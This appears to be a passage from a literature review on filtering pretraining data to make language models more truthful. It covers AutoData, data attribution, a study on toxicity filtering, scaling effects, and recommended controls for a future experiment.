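Written criteria can therefore improve what a model learns, at least when people can recognise good examples. The same procedure may not work for truthfulness, because the criteria would reproduce the annotators' mistakes about which pages are true. The model had also already gone through ordinary pretraining, where it could have learned myths from text that was not selected using the criteria.

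*AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human judge in step 4 with retraining. A language model writes a program that selects documents, a small model trains on the selection, and the result guides the next attempt. In one experiment, the program could use three counts that Gemini 3 Flash had made for each document: false claims, reasoning steps and invalid reasoning steps. The best selection based on these counts reached 0.9502 bits per byte, compared with 0.9504 for simple word statistics and 0.9518 for random selection. The gap between the first two is much smaller than the spread among random selections (0.0008), so it is not evidence that counting false claims helped. Bits per byte was also unsuitable for measuring truthfulness, because it rewarded the model for predicting unseen pages from the same corpus, including any myths on them.

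Other work has selected text for fine-tuning. *Follow the Features* (2026) chose instruction examples by how strongly they activate the features of a sparse autoencoder. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* did measure factual accuracy, but it filtered individual claims and didn't use descriptions of how collections differ.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), a position paper without new experiments, proposes a more ambitious plan. Data attribution estimates how much each training document contributed to some behaviour of a model. Matlin and colleagues want researchers to work out what the influential documents have in common and turn that into a reusable rule for selecting text. They warn that a readable label for these documents is only a hypothesis, because their wording, structure or source could produce the same attribution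 scores.

They illustrate this with a 2025 study of toxicity by Coalson and colleagues. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxic output by 10% at most. Removing half of them reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. The scores had picked out common function words and isolated odd tokens along with toxic passages. When the researchers corrected for this and penalised only about 2% of the tokens during training, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10. A more accurate description of the problem thus led to a much more effective fix. Toxic passages are easier to locate than false ones, though, because toxicity is visible in the wording.

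Anyone who runs the missing experiment will have to choose model sizes carefully. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that unfiltered text can overtake filtered text, but only when the model is large enough and trains for enough steps. Similarly, Meng and colleagues' selected text beat randomly selected text in a model with 125 million parameters but not in one with 1.3 billion. Both results are about how well models predict text, and truthfulness may change differently with size.

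The experiment also needs more than one comparison model. The filtered corpus may produce a more truthful model simply because the filter happened to remove spam, so a third model should train on a corpus from which a simple spam filter has removed the same amount of text. Matlin and colleagues add that cheaper methods should get the same total budget as the description-based filter, including the money spent on finding the descriptions.

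Finally, the researchers should not use the same program to filter the corpus and to grade the answers. If the program classified a myth as true, it would leave the myth in the training text and then mark the model's repetition of it as correct. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* used the same checking model and reference documents for one of its filters and for its final evaluation.
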